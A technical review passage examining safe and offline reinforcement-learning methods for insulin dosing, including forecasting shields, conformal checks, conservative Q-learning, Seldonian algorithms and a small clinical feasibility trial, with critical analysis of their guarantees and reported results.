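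PCPO shows that a shield can do little when all of a policy's proposals are poor, because it can only choose among them. In type 2 patients without a pump, variability rose for three algorithms, and time in range improved by less than one point for two of these. Kwon and colleagues attribute the extra variability to rescue carbohydrate, which raises glucose abruptly but prevents a dangerous low. Their event counts support this. For TRPO-Lagrangian, the rate of low-glucose events fell from 20.8% to 14.0%, while the rate of high-glucose events rose from 0.7% to 3.6%. CRPO's large gain in the same group may come from a single run, since the reported spread across random seeds is exactly zero.

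The team also built a simpler shield from fixed rules of the kind found in commercial pumps, such as blocking insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. On time in range and the risk index, the forecasting shield usually won. On lows in type 1 diabetes, the fixed rules did better: CPO's rate of low-glucose events fell from 12.4% to 1.8% with the rules, but only to 5.5% with the forecasts. The rules paid for this with many more highs. Which shield is safer depends on how much worse one considers a low than a high, and for a person asleep at home the difference is large. (These event rates are not shares of the day. For some policies, the lows, highs and time in range add up to much less than 100%.)

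A later test in the same paper makes the gains look less certain. Kwon and colleagues reported results for virtual patients who ignored some recommendations and, for comparison, for patients who followed all of them. When patients followed every recommendation, CPO's average gain across the three diabetes settings was 3.5 points, whereas the main results imply 7.8. The team does not explain the difference. When patients followed only half of the recommendations, most algorithms still gained between 2 and 5 points.

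### A guarantee for one forecast

Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about the shield. Write *G* for true glucose, *Ĝ* for the forecast and *T* for the forecast window. The theorem assumes that, for any action, the forecast is unlikely to be too high by more than a margin ε at any moment in the window:

$$\Pr\Bigl(\max_{\tau \in [t,\,t+T]} \bigl(\hat G_\tau - G_\tau\bigr) \le \varepsilon\Bigr) \;\ge\; 1 - \alpha$$

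If the shield permits only actions whose forecast glucose stays at or above 70 + ε, each permitted action keeps true glucose at or above 70 throughout the window with probability at least 1 − α. For example, when ε = 10, if the forecast never goes below 80 and is never more than 10 too high, true glucose never goes below 70.

Safety therefore depends on whether a margin of 10 mg/dL is enough. Kwon and colleagues set it at about twice the forecaster's root mean square error of 4.4 mg/dL. But the theorem requires a limit on the largest overestimate during two hours, which can be much bigger than the root mean square error. Errors were also far larger in another of the paper's tests, on unseen patients. Even after the network adapts to the individual, the average error is 30 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes, 16 for adolescents and 13 for adults. It exceeds 10 in five of the nine groups.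 If a child's forecast has a minimum of 85 and is 30 too high, the shield permits an action that lowers the child's glucose to 55. The average error also counts forecasts that are too low, which are harmless here, but α can't be small for these five groups unless nearly all the errors are underestimates.

Kwon and colleagues trained and tested the forecaster on data from the same simulator, GlucoSim, so its measured errors do not include any error caused by differences between GlucoSim and a real person. They acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. The training data also came from a policy trained with CPO, so the forecaster may be less accurate in the situations that another algorithm's policy creates.

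Choosing among several forecasts weakens the guarantee further, because the assumption covers only one action at a time. Suppose the shield checks three boluses with four amounts of carbohydrate each, and each of the 12 forecasts has a 1% chance of being dangerously optimistic. The chance that at least one is dangerously optimistic is 11% if the errors are independent, but stays at 1% if all the forecasts share the same error because they concern the same patient. In general, it can be as high as 12%, or *k* times α for *k* forecasts.

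Suppose, as an extreme case, that all 12 combinations would cause low blood glucose. The shield would permit one only if the forecaster made an error, so every permitted action would be dangerous. The 1% is the chance that a given action is both dangerous and permitted, which can be much lower than the chance that a permitted action is dangerous.

The guarantee also covers only the forecast window. Insulin from a bolus at 12:30 can still cause a low at 3:00, half an hour after the two-hour forecast ends. Later checks will include the insulin still active and may recommend carbohydrate in time, but the theorem does not guarantee this. A policy makes 288 decisions a day, so keeping the chance of any failure in a day to 5% by adding up the chances for each decision would require α to be at most 1 in 5,760. A forecaster whose average error exceeds its own margin is far from meeting that requirement.

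Finally, the theorem applies to a shield that blocks flagged actions, but the shield in the experiments only makes them less likely. Blocking them outright would remove this mismatch, if there is a safe fallback for when every checked action fails. The time-in-range results were measured in a simulator and don't depend on the theorem, which adds little to them.

### Measuring the margin instead of assuming it

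One way to improve the margin is to base it on the forecaster's past errors. *Conformal prediction* does this by choosing a margin that most of those errors stayed within. If future errors come from the same distribution as past ones, the next error will exceed the margin only about as often as the designer allowed.

Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, use this idea in a controller called TSODE. Every three minutes, a learning program proposes a bolus of up to three units, and a neural network forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes. The weighted average of the forecast, minus the conformal margin, must be at least 120 mg/dL. For instance, if 98.2% of past errors were at most 14 mg/dL, the margin is 14 and the average must be at least 134. A second test requires that glucose not fall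 too quickly. If the proposed dose fails either test, the controller searches for the largest dose below it that passes both, and gives no bolus if it finds none.

In Simglucose, three virtual adults spent 87.9% of the time in range and 6.1% below 70 mg/dL. Two of the three spent 9.1% and 7.6% of the time below 70 mg/dL, well above the clinical limit of 4%. The system allows its tests a total failure rate of only 2%, but they check a 30-minute average and a slope, not the lowest glucose over the hours in which insulin acts. The controller also skips the forecast test when glucose is high and rising, which is when it has most reason to give a large dose. As printed, the slope test adds the margin where it should subtract it, so a less certain forecast passes more easily, though this may be only a misprint.

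The lows would probably have been worse without these checks. A PID controller left the same three adults below 70 for 10% to 25% of the time. The comparison on a new patient is less favourable to TSODE than Liu and colleagues present it. They trained TSODE on two adults and tested it on the third, who spent 88.9% of the time in range and 3.8% below 70. They compare this with 75.1% in range for the PID controller, but that figure is for a different patient in their table. With the PID controller, the third adult spent 89.3% of the time in range and 10.0% below 70, so TSODE reduced lows without increasing time in range.

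Each adult also went through 30 days of learning before the two weeks that Liu and colleagues report. Anyone proposing to do the same with a person would need to know how much hypoglycaemia occurred in those 30 days.

### Safeguards during learning

The conformal check and GlucoSim's shield screen individual doses. Other safeguards act on the learning process, which matters if a policy will keep adapting outside the simulator.

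*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines reinforcement learning with model-predictive control. While a PPO policy trains on one virtual patient, a second network learns to forecast that patient's glucose. Once the forecasts' typical error falls below 15 mg/dL, the system simulates 30 possible courses of the next half hour before each decision and discards the unsafe ones. It then gives the first dose from the best remaining option and trains the policy to imitate that choice. With this limiter, virtual adults spent 72.5% of the time in the target glucose range, 2.5 percentage points more than with the baseline, and severe highs and lows did not increase.

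The paper defines an unsafe half-hour in two ways, one with a lower threshold of 54 mg/dL and one with 70. The difference matters because the typical forecast error is 15 mg/dL. A forecast of 55 passes the 54 threshold, but the true value could easily be 40, the level at which the simulation ends in a catastrophic failure.

If all 30 half-hours are unsafe, a fallback rule multiplies the policy's dose by

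$$\text{coef} \times \frac{G_t}{112.517} \times \left(\frac{G_t}{G_{t-1}}\right)^2$$

where *G<sub>t</sub>* is the current glucose, *G<sub>t−1</sub>* the previous reading and *coef* a factor that is lower at night. For daytime glucose of 90 that was 100 five minutes ago, the multiplier is 0.65. For glucose of 300 that was 290, it is 2.85. The safety rule can thus nearly triple the insulin dose at a moment when the forecasts have found no safe option, and the formula takes no account of the insulin already active.

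A simpler measure is to stop insulin when glucose falls below a fixed level. In *Deep reinforcement learning for Type 1 Diabetes*, Marchetti, Sasso and colleagues (2025) did this in a controller that combines two PPO models with insulin bounds tuned to each patient. Time in range for ten virtual adults was 69.3% with this controller and 61.7% with a single PPO model. The two controllers differed in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cut-off.

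*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning-based Artificial Pancreas Systems* presents Safe Rollback Policy Optimization, an algorithm that monitors time in the healthy range after each update to a PPO policy and returns to the last safe version if safety has declined. Compared with ordinary PPO, it reduced the failure rate from 2.79% to 0.38% in virtual adults and from 4.93% to 1.42% in adolescents. However, the algorithm has to use the worse policy for a while before it can detect the decline. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real patient would need a shield or a clinician to protect them during that time.

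### Starting from a policy that is safe for everyone

*Constrained meta-learning* prepares for unfamiliar patients, the problem that Kwon and colleagues exposed, by training on many simulated patients to learn how to adapt quickly to a new one. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) add a safety guarantee during adaptation. In the simulator, their algorithm learns a collection of policies such that, for almost any patient, at least one is nearly optimal. It also learns a single policy that satisfies the limit on expected cost for all patients. With a new patient, it starts from this safe policy and gradually mixes in policies from the collection. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy used during adaptation stays within the limit. How much experience the algorithm needs with the new patient depends on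 how varied the patients are, rather than on the number of possible states and actions.

This requires a policy that is safe for every patient with some margin. For insulin, whether such a policy exists depends on what the safety constraint penalizes. If it penalizes only low glucose, a policy that gives almost no insulin qualifies, although patients could not survive on it for long. If it also penalizes high glucose, a dose large enough for the most insulin-resistant patient may be dangerous for the most sensitive one, and the designers may have to loosen the limit or narrow the range of patients.

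The guarantee still applies only to an average, and a mixture of policies can meet it even if one of them is unsafe. In Ni and Kamgarpour's definition, a mixture picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. Suppose a safe policy keeps a patient below 70 mg/dL for 2% of the day and a riskier one for 20%. A mixture that picks the safe policy nine times out of ten has an expected value of 3.8% and satisfies a 4% limit, but whenever it picks the riskier policy, the patient spends almost five hours of the day with low glucose.

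Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm also has to measure how similar two patients are. It uses total variation, which is of little use for purely deterministic glucose equations, as it was in the simulation lemma. They tested the method in a gridworld, where a program moves from square to square on a small board, so nobody yet knows how well it would work with a drug whose effect is delayed and a noisy sensor.

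## Conservative learning from recorded insulin doses

Nearly all the insulin policies described so far learned by giving doses to virtual patients. Offline reinforcement learning instead uses records, such as a year of readings and doses from somebody's insulin pump. Ordinary Q-learning can be run on these records, updating its estimates as if the program had just given each recorded dose itself, but it tends to fail because the program overestimates the value of doses that nobody tried and then chooses them.

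### How an untried dose comes out on top

The problem comes from the target that Q-learning moves its estimates towards, *r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*). The maximum covers every dose available in the next state, including doses that nobody gave in that state. A neural network estimates values for those doses too, by extrapolating from the doses in its training data.

Suppose the records contain 100 lunches like the one in the first example, with glucose at 150 mg/dL and 60 grams of carbohydrate. The patient took three units before 60 of them, five before the other 40, and never took eight. For simplicity, lunch is the only decision of the day, so the value of a dose is the average reward that follows it.

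| Dose | Times recorded | True value | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 units | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 units | 0 | 2 | 11 |

Between three and five units, the value rises by one point per unit, and the network extrapolates this trend to higher doses. Q-learning therefore picks eight units, with a predicted value of 11 points, but the patient has severe hypoglycemia and the actual value is 2.

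A program that could experiment would give eight units once or twice, measure the result and lower its estimate. With fixed data, the estimate stays at 11. If there were also a breakfast decision, the target for that decision would include the 11, so the program would overestimate the value of any breakfast dose that leads to this lunch, even one that the records cover well. More records of lunches at three and five units wouldn't help, because they contain no information about eight.

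Taking the maximum favours overestimates, just as picking the best policy in a simulator does, even if the network doesn't tend to extrapolate upwards. If ten untried doses have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest estimate is on average about 3 points too high.

### Three ways to stay near the records

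*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues introduced in 2018, restricts the choice of dose. One network, *G*(*a* | *s*), estimates how often each dose occurs in the records in a given state. In the version for a fixed list of doses, the policy considers only those that are at least a fraction τ as likely as the most common one:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \,:\, G(a\mid s)\,\ge\,\tau \max_{a'} G(a'\mid s)} Q(s,a)$$

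The same restriction applies to the maximum in the target. With τ = 0.3, five units qualifies because it is 40/60, or 0.67, times as common as three units. Eight units does not qualify, so the policy picks five. When doses are continuous, a network trained to imitate the records generates several candidate doses, a second network adjusts each one slightly, and the policy picks the one with the highest value.

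*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL), from Kumar and colleagues in 2020, leaves every dose available but changes the estimates. It minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Bigl[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\,[Q(s,a)]\Bigr] \;+\; \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\bigr]$$

where *D* is the set of records and *y* the usual target. The last term is ordinary Q-learning. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes all the values down, the highest ones hardest. The subtracted term pushes the values of recorded doses up. The weight α sets how strongly both pushes count.

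In the lunch example, the first downward push falls almost entirely (95%) on eight units. Nothing in the records pushes that estimate back up, so it sinks for as long as training continues. The estimates for the two recorded doses settle where the pushes balance the error term:

$$Q(a) = y(a) + \alpha\left(1 - \frac{p(a)}{\beta(a)}\right), \qquad p(a) = \frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(a')}}$$

Here β(*a*) is the share of the records with dose *a*. Solving this for a weak and a strong penalty gives

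| Dose | Share of records | Ordinary Q-learning | CQL, α = 1 | CQL, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 60% | 6 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| 5 units | 40% | 8 | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| 8 units | 0% | 11 | keeps falling | keeps falling |
| Dose chosen | | 8 units | 5 units | 3 units |

With α = 1, CQL correctly picks five units. With α = 10, it picks three units, the most common dose, although five worked better in the records. The switch happens at α = 4.8, and above that CQL behaves much like plain imitation. CQL doesn't lower every estimate, since the table shows that the estimate for three units is now above its true value of 6. In a real network, the estimates for different doses share weights, so the estimate for eight units would not fall forever, and lowering it could also lower the estimates for nearby doses.

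*TD3-BC*, which Fujimoto and Gu published in 2021, adds imitation to the training of the policy:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\bigl[\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\bigr], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\text{mean of }|Q|}$$

The first term rewards doses with a high estimated value, and the second penalises the squared distance from the recorded dose. A higher α makes the policy less conservative here, the opposite of its effect in CQL. At lunch, minimising the penalty alone would give the average recorded dose of 3.8 units. With α = 2.5, the value term raises that to about 4.0.

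Nobody in the records took four units. That is harmless here, but an average can be misleading when the records mix two different practices. If half the nurses stopped an infusion in some situation and the other half doubled its rate, the average would be to leave the rate unchanged, which none of them did.

Researchers who learn a simulator from the records can be cautious in a similar way, by subtracting a penalty wherever its predictions are uncertain.

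### Thirty virtual patients and a recorded controller

Emerson, Guy and McConville (2023), in *Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control*, compared the three methods on Simglucose's 30 virtual patients. To stand in for records of past practice, they used doses from a PID controller, which they tuned separately for each patient and ran for the equivalent of 208 days. They added noise to vary the records. The background insulin drifted randomly around the controller's output, and the mealtime doses came from carbohydrate estimates with a 10% error.

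The learned policies controlled only the background insulin, while a standard formula continued to calculate the mealtime doses. Each policy received the last four hours of glucose readings and estimates of how much insulin and carbohydrate were still active. The baselines were the PID controller and a recurrent soft actor-critic program (SAC-RNN) that learned online by trial and error.

| Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Tests ended by extreme glucose |
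|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 65.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| TD3-BC | 65.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| PID | 61.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| CQL | 56.2% | 0.1% | 0% |
| SAC-RNN (online) | 34.9% | 4.1% | 13.3% |

TD3-BC raised time in range by 3.7 percentage points, or almost an hour a day, without increasing hypoglycaemia. BCQ gained slightly more time in range but more than doubled the time below 70 mg/dL. The largest safety benefit was in children, for whom TD3-BC cut the time below 70 from 1.7% to 0.3%.

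Some of TD3-BC's gain over the PID controller may not be due to learning, as Emerson and colleagues acknowledge, because TD3-BC received information about carbohydrate and the PID controller did not. The online program did very badly, but they tested it as it stood at the end of training, whereas earlier studies had kept the best version from training. Testing the final version is closer to how a program that keeps learning would behave in a patient, but it makes online learning look worse than it does in those studies.

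In one harder test, patients overestimated their carbohydrate by 20% or 40% on average and so took too much insulin at meals. TD3-BC did better than the PID controller at every level, and at 40% its patients spent 0.6 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL. Oddly, time in range rose for both controllers as the overdoses grew. This suggests that the usual doses were somewhat low, which makes the test milder than it sounds.

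In another test, meal times varied with a standard deviation of zero, 30 or 60 minutes. TD3-BC's time in range was at least 3.7 points higher than the PID controller's at all three settings. With perfectly regular meals, its time below 70 rose by about 0.2 points, possibly because such regular records contain too little variety to learn from. Missing sensor readings did more damage and lowered TD3-BC's time in range by about 7 points. Emerson and colleagues filled the gaps with the target glucose level, and nothing in the policy's input distinguished these values from real readings.

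The training records and the tests came from the same simulator, so the study shows that the methods can work with a limited set of records, but not how they would perform on a patient whose physiology differs from the simulator's equations. The records also lacked the confounding found in hospital data, because the simulated controller based its doses on glucose readings that the policy also received.

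### Records from real patients

Researchers can train a policy on real records without a simulator, but they still need a way to test it. Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, trained BCQ and TD3-BC on seven weeks of data from each of six people with type 1 diabetes. To test the policies, they fitted differential equations to the same people's data and let the policies control the insulin in those equations. Both methods increased time in range for all six people.

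Deng and colleagues allowed the policies to infuse up to twice the highest recorded rate, because most of the six people had frequent highs and seemed to need more insulin. The upper half of that range contains no recorded doses for the policies to stay close to, so the fitted equations have to extrapolate there. The policies seldom used the maximum rate, but only one of the six people had noticeable lows, so a policy that gives too much insulin would be hard to detect from the data.

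*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) uses records from 25 adults to train a glucose predictor for each person. The learning algorithms were both trained and tested on experience simulated by this predictor. Once an hour, the policy advises the person to inject insulin, eat something or do nothing. A combination of conservative Q-learning (CQL) and imitation kept glucose in range 85.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% for PPO learning online.

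A random policy in the same table reached 61.8%. If it chose evenly among the three kinds of advice and among the permitted doses of 2 to 15 units, it would inject about eight times a day, totaling about 68 units, at times unrelated to meals. Such dosing would put a person in serious danger. The predictor seems to greatly underestimate the harm of bad dosing, which makes the 85.5% hard to interpret.

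Hospitals have far more data. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, trained a version of CQL on records from the first 24 hours after heart surgery for 5,228 intensive-care patients. This version estimates the whole range of possible returns for each dose, so that averaging doesn't hide a rare episode of low blood sugar. In off-policy evaluation on 920 other patients from the same hospital, the policy's estimated return was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the doctors. On 649 patients from other hospitals, it was −0.63 for the policy and −1.02 for the doctors.

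The first comparison overstates the policy's advantage, because Desman and colleagues trained 200 models and kept the one with the best estimate on those same 920 patients. At the other hospitals, the advantage was less than a third as large. Patients with steady glucose are also easy to dose, so doctors would tend to agree with even a mediocre policy on them. This could explain why glucose was in range most often when the doctors gave the dose that the policy recommends.

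The team also had two endocrinologists work out hourly doses for 20 patients after seeing how each patient's glucose had developed. For patients from the original hospital, the policy's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by 0.9 units on average, while the doses actually given differed by 1.97. For patients from the other hospitals, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24 units. Two intensivists who did not know where each plan came from rated the policy's plans at least as highly as the clinicians'. These results make gross errors less likely, but they measure agreement with experts, and no patient received the policy's doses.

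Conservative learning also doesn't protect against incorrect records. Researchers commonly average hospital data over intervals of one to four hours to get evenly spaced decisions. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* reports that, in intensive-care insulin records, when a glucose reading and the dose change made in response fell into the same interval, averaging reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of cases. For example, if a nurse raises the infusion because glucose has jumped, the processed data can show the jump after the increase, and a learning algorithm could wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose.

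The same paper measures the harm in a simulator, with a trained policy standing in for the doctor. CQL beat this simulated doctor when it learned from the original records, but did worse than the doctor when it learned from four-hour averages. Off-policy evaluation on averaged records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as good as those the policies achieved. Desman and colleagues averaged over one hour, an interval at which such reversals are already common, so their results may have the same problem.

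In *Insulin4RL*, Frost and Harris (2026) therefore published a dataset that keeps the original timing, with a decision at every glucose measurement. It contains 376,310 insulin decisions in 12,209 intensive-care patients. CQL again improved on the doctors' estimated results. Frost and Harris caution that off-policy evaluation, the only kind they used, can hide poor policies. The resampling paper reviews 50 offline studies in healthcare, of which 45 also used only retrospective evaluation and three tested their policy prospectively in people.

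### Releasing a policy only if it passes a test

The three conservative methods always return a policy, however thin the data. *Seldonian* algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, may decline to. Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* applies the idea to a bolus calculator:

$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{CR} + \frac{\text{glucose} - \text{target}}{CF}$$

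*CR* is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and *CF* is how far one unit lowers glucose. A doctor proposes a range for each, here 5 to 15 for *CR* and 15 to 25 for *CF*. Every day the patient uses a random pair from these ranges. The algorithm looks for a smaller region, a third of the area, that gives better glucose control without more hypoglycaemia.

The algorithm first splits the recorded days in half. On one half, it searches for the range with the best estimated reward. On the other half, it tests safety by estimating the new range's average score for low glucose, giving more weight to recorded days whose settings fall inside that range. It then calculates a lower bound that the true score exceeds with 95% confidence. If this bound is at least −5.4, the score of the doctor's original range, the algorithm releases the new range. Otherwise it returns "no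 solution found", and the patient stays on the original range.

Testing on separate data keeps settings that were merely lucky in the search from looking safer than they are. A simplified calculation shows how the amount of data enters. Suppose a proposed range has an average score of −4.6 on *n* test days, with a standard deviation of 5. A common lower bound is

$$\bar{x} - t_{0.95,\,n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

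With 100 days this gives −5.43, which narrowly fails. With 400 days it gives −5.01, and the same range passes.

In the toolkit's experiment on one virtual adult, the algorithm began to return solutions with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to return one every time. Over 100 repetitions, it never returned a range that broke the requirement. The same search without the safety test sometimes did, even with 100 days of data.

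However, the new range only has to be no worse than the old one, which performed very badly. Under the penalty in the published code, a score of −5.4 corresponds to a steady glucose of about 57 mg/dL. A 60-gram lunch calls for 12 units of insulin at the bottom of the doctor's range for *CR*, three times as much as at the top, and the tutorial shows a day with *CR* = 5 when glucose plummets until the simulation stops. Collecting such data from a real person would be unacceptable. The Seldonian Toolkit presents the example as a proof of concept.

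The guarantee also assumes that the recorded days are independent draws from one distribution and that later days come from the same distribution. The patient's eating habits and response to insulin must therefore stay the same. If she catches flu, takes up running or becomes pregnant, the 95% guarantee no longer applies. It also does not apply to other patients. Covering them would require records from a random sample of patients, and the result would hold on average for the population they came from, not for each person in it.

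The 95% figure means that the procedure releases a range that breaks the requirement in at most 5% of the datasets it might have received. It does not mean that the patient is free of hypoglycaemia on 95% of days. The 5% limit applies to each attempt, so if the algorithm finds no solution and the team tries again every month with new, independent data, the chance of at least one wrong release could reach about 40% after ten attempts.

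### What caution costs

In the comparison by Emerson and colleagues, CQL had the least hypoglycaemia of any controller, but its time in range was 5 percentage points lower than that of the PID controller whose records it learned from. A patient would have done better to keep the PID controller, unless avoiding a few minutes of hypoglycaemia a day was worth losing more than an hour in range.

A policy that stays close to past practice can repeat its mistakes. When Emerson and colleagues replaced the best PID settings with the 20th best, TD3-BC still improved on the controller it learned from, raising time in range by 3.9 points and cutting time below 70 by 4.7 points. But compared with learning from the best settings, time in range was 13 points lower and time below 70 was about 8 points higher, which brought time below 70 to roughly twice the clinical limit of 4%. "Conservative" here means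 staying close to the data, so if doctors routinely give too much insulin, a conservative method tends to favor doing the same.

The methods can improve on past practice where doctors gave similar patients different doses. In the heart surgery study, the policy and the doctors disagreed most at a glucose of about 140 mg/dL, where the doctors gave around 6 units of insulin and the policy recommended less than 2. CQL could learn this from the records because some patients in similar states had presumably received little insulin. If every doctor had followed the same protocol exactly, CQL would have had no alternative doses to compare.

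The parameter α or τ sets how cautious the learned policy is, and there is no safe way to try different values on patients. Emerson and colleagues therefore kept the settings from the original papers. Deng and colleagues searched for good settings, so their choice depends on how they scored the candidates.

When a rough simulator is available, training in it may work better than staying close to the records. Emerson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fox on a single virtual adult, in which offline methods learned competent policies but did worse than a program trained online in a deliberately imperfect simulator. One patient is weak evidence, but the result suggests that training in a moderately wrong model can produce a better policy than staying within the data, at least when the policy does not exploit the model's errors.

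## Insulin advice tested outside the simulator

In the summer of 2022, doctors at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai treated 16 people with type 2 diabetes with help from RL-DITR, a program that proposed each patient's insulin doses. People with type 2 diabetes usually still make some insulin but respond to it weakly. According to *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the program learned partly by imitating doctors and partly by trial and error in a simulator fitted to hospital records. Doctors on a ward adjust patients' insulin injections from day to day, so they have time to check a program's advice before anyone acts on it.

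### A patient model fitted to hospital records

The records came from 12,981 inpatients and covered 119,941 days of treatment. Wang and colleagues divided each day into seven periods, from before breakfast to bedtime. For each period, they gave the program the patient's glucose readings, insulin doses, laboratory results, diagnoses and symptoms.

Their patient model consists of three neural networks. The first condenses the patient's history into a list of numbers that serves as the state. The second takes the state and a proposed dose and predicts the next state and the reward. The third converts a state into a glucose level. Repeating the prediction seven times gives a forecast for the whole next day.

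For patients outside the training data, the forecasts differed from measured glucose by 38 mg/dL on average, and by 41 mg/dL in an external test set. A forecast of 100 mg/dL therefore can't rule out hypoglycaemia. The seven periods also leave out the night, so the model had little chance to learn which doses cause overnight hypoglycaemia.

The reward depends only on glucose. It peaks at 1 near 112 mg/dL, falls to 0 at 180 and reaches −1 at about 219. Any reading below 70 also scores −1, so a glucose of 220 is penalized as heavily as a glucose of 40, and no separate safety constraint corrects for this. These values assume the usual risk formula, because the printed version lacks a pair of brackets and would give −1 at every glucose level.

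### What an accurate forecast leaves open

Even a patient model with much smaller errors could mislead a policy, because the test compares its forecasts only with what happened after the doses that doctors gave. Suppose a simple model predicts glucose after lunch as

$$G_{\text{after}} = G_{\text{before}} + m - s\,u$$

where *m* is the rise from the meal, *s* the fall per unit of insulin and *u* the dose. If doctors always gave five units with this lunch, and glucose always returned to where it started, the records show only that *m* equals 5*s*. A rise of 100 with a fall of 20 per unit fits perfectly, and so does a rise of 50 with a fall of 10 per unit. Now a policy proposes eight units for a patient at 120 mg/dL. One version of the model predicts a glucose of 60 and the other predicts 90, and no amount of checking against the old records can show which is right. Records with varied doses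 help, but only if the doses varied for reasons unrelated to how the patient would respond.

A high score for forecasting glucose may provide little information about insulin, as a study presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence shows. In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Basu, Kondrup and colleagues trained a glucose predictor on a single virtual adult in Simglucose, then tested it, without further training, on a real person from the Ohio type 1 diabetes dataset. The predicted glucose fell in the same zone (low, target or high) as the measured glucose in 91.31% of cases.

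The forecasts looked only five minutes ahead, and glucose seldom changes much in that time. If a person's glucose crosses from one zone to another 20 times a day, always predicting that the zone will stay the same is right for 268 of the day's 288 readings, or 93%. Basu and colleagues do not compare their predictor with this rule. They also discarded all readings below 70 and above 200 mg/dL, so the test included no hypoglycaemia, and the "low" zone appears to run from 70 to 80. The remaining 1,911 samples all came from one man.

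The predictor also reached its score without his mealtime doses, which Basu and colleagues left out of the test. If a model can forecast this well without a person's largest insulin doses, its accuracy is very weak evidence that it has learned the effects of insulin. Basu and colleagues recognise the limits of such data and did not use the Ohio records to judge their dosing policies.

The researchers tested the policies on virtual patients instead. They wanted to shorten the learning period for a new patient by starting from a glucose model of a similar patient. To find similar patients, they gave each one the smallest available dose without food and measured how quickly glucose rose from 100 to 120 mg/dL. Starting from a patient in the same group sped up learning, while starting from one in a different group helped little. In one virtual adult, the learned policy kept glucose between 70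 and 200 mg/dL for an average of 6.8 hours before the run ended, compared with 3.5 hours for both standard dosing and a PID controller. This is a clear improvement, but glucose still left that range within seven hours on average, so the policy is far from ready for a clinical trial.

### Keeping the policy close to the doctors

RL-DITR's patient model has the same weakness as any model fitted to past treatment, but the weakness matters less if the policy stays near doses that doctors have used. Wang and colleagues encouraged this by training the policy to minimise a sum of three terms with equal weights:

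$$-\sum_t R_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \sum_t \hat R_t \log \pi(\hat a_t \mid s_t) \;+\; L_{\text{SL}}(a_t, \hat a_t)$$

Here *a* is the recorded dose, *R* the total reward that followed it, *â* the policy's own dose and *R̂* the total reward the patient model predicts for it. The first term makes recorded doses more likely if good glucose levels followed. The middle term does the same for the policy's own doses, using the simulated outcome. The last term penalises any difference between the policy's dose and the doctor's.

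Only the middle term can lead the policy to a dose that doctors did not give. Despite the penalty for differing from doctors, the policy may still recommend an unusual dose if the patient model predicts a large enough benefit. To plan a day's treatment, the program simulates several sequences of doses, keeps the ten best at every step and recommends the one with the highest predicted value. This search again favours doses whose benefits the patient model overestimates.

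On past records, the policy's doses differed from the doctors' by 1.1 units on average, a smaller error than that of the other programs Wang and colleagues tried. A program that copied the doctors perfectly would have an error of zero, so this measure cannot show that reinforcement learning improved on the doctors' dosing, although Wang and colleagues present the result as a sign of superior dosing.

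### From old records to sixteen patients

The team then tested the policy in four steps.

| Test | Patients | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from a hospital used in training | 40 | 15 doctors at three levels of experience | Average difference from specialists' doses: 1.18 units for the program; 1.46, 1.27 and 0.95 for junior, intermediate and senior doctors |
| Records from another hospital | 45 | The treating doctors' plans | Specialists preferred the program's plan in 64.2% of comparisons, and in 65.8% when they repeated the review |
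| Live advice on the ward | 20 | None | Doctors adopted 77.5% of plans at the second review |
| Feasibility trial | 16 | None | Average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL |

Only the feasibility trial measured how a group of patients responded to the advice, while the other tests measured whether doctors approved of it. Doctors can catch absurd doses, but they can also make the same mistakes as the program. The specialists who set the reference doses in the first comparison worked at Zhongshan, whose records had supplied much of the training data, so their doses and the program's may have agreed partly because both reflected the same local habits.

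Doctors on the ward were more willing to adopt the program's plans after working with it for at least two weeks. Wang and colleagues interpret this as growing trust, which seems right. But trust can grow even if the advice doesn't improve, and a doctor who trusts a program may check it less carefully.

The feasibility trial lasted up to five days per patient. Doctors reviewed the advice twice a day and adopted 90.2% of it. Between the first and last 24 hours, time in range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 70 mg/dL barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia. These figures include the night because the patients wore continuous sensors, but the doctors did not use the sensor data to choose doses.

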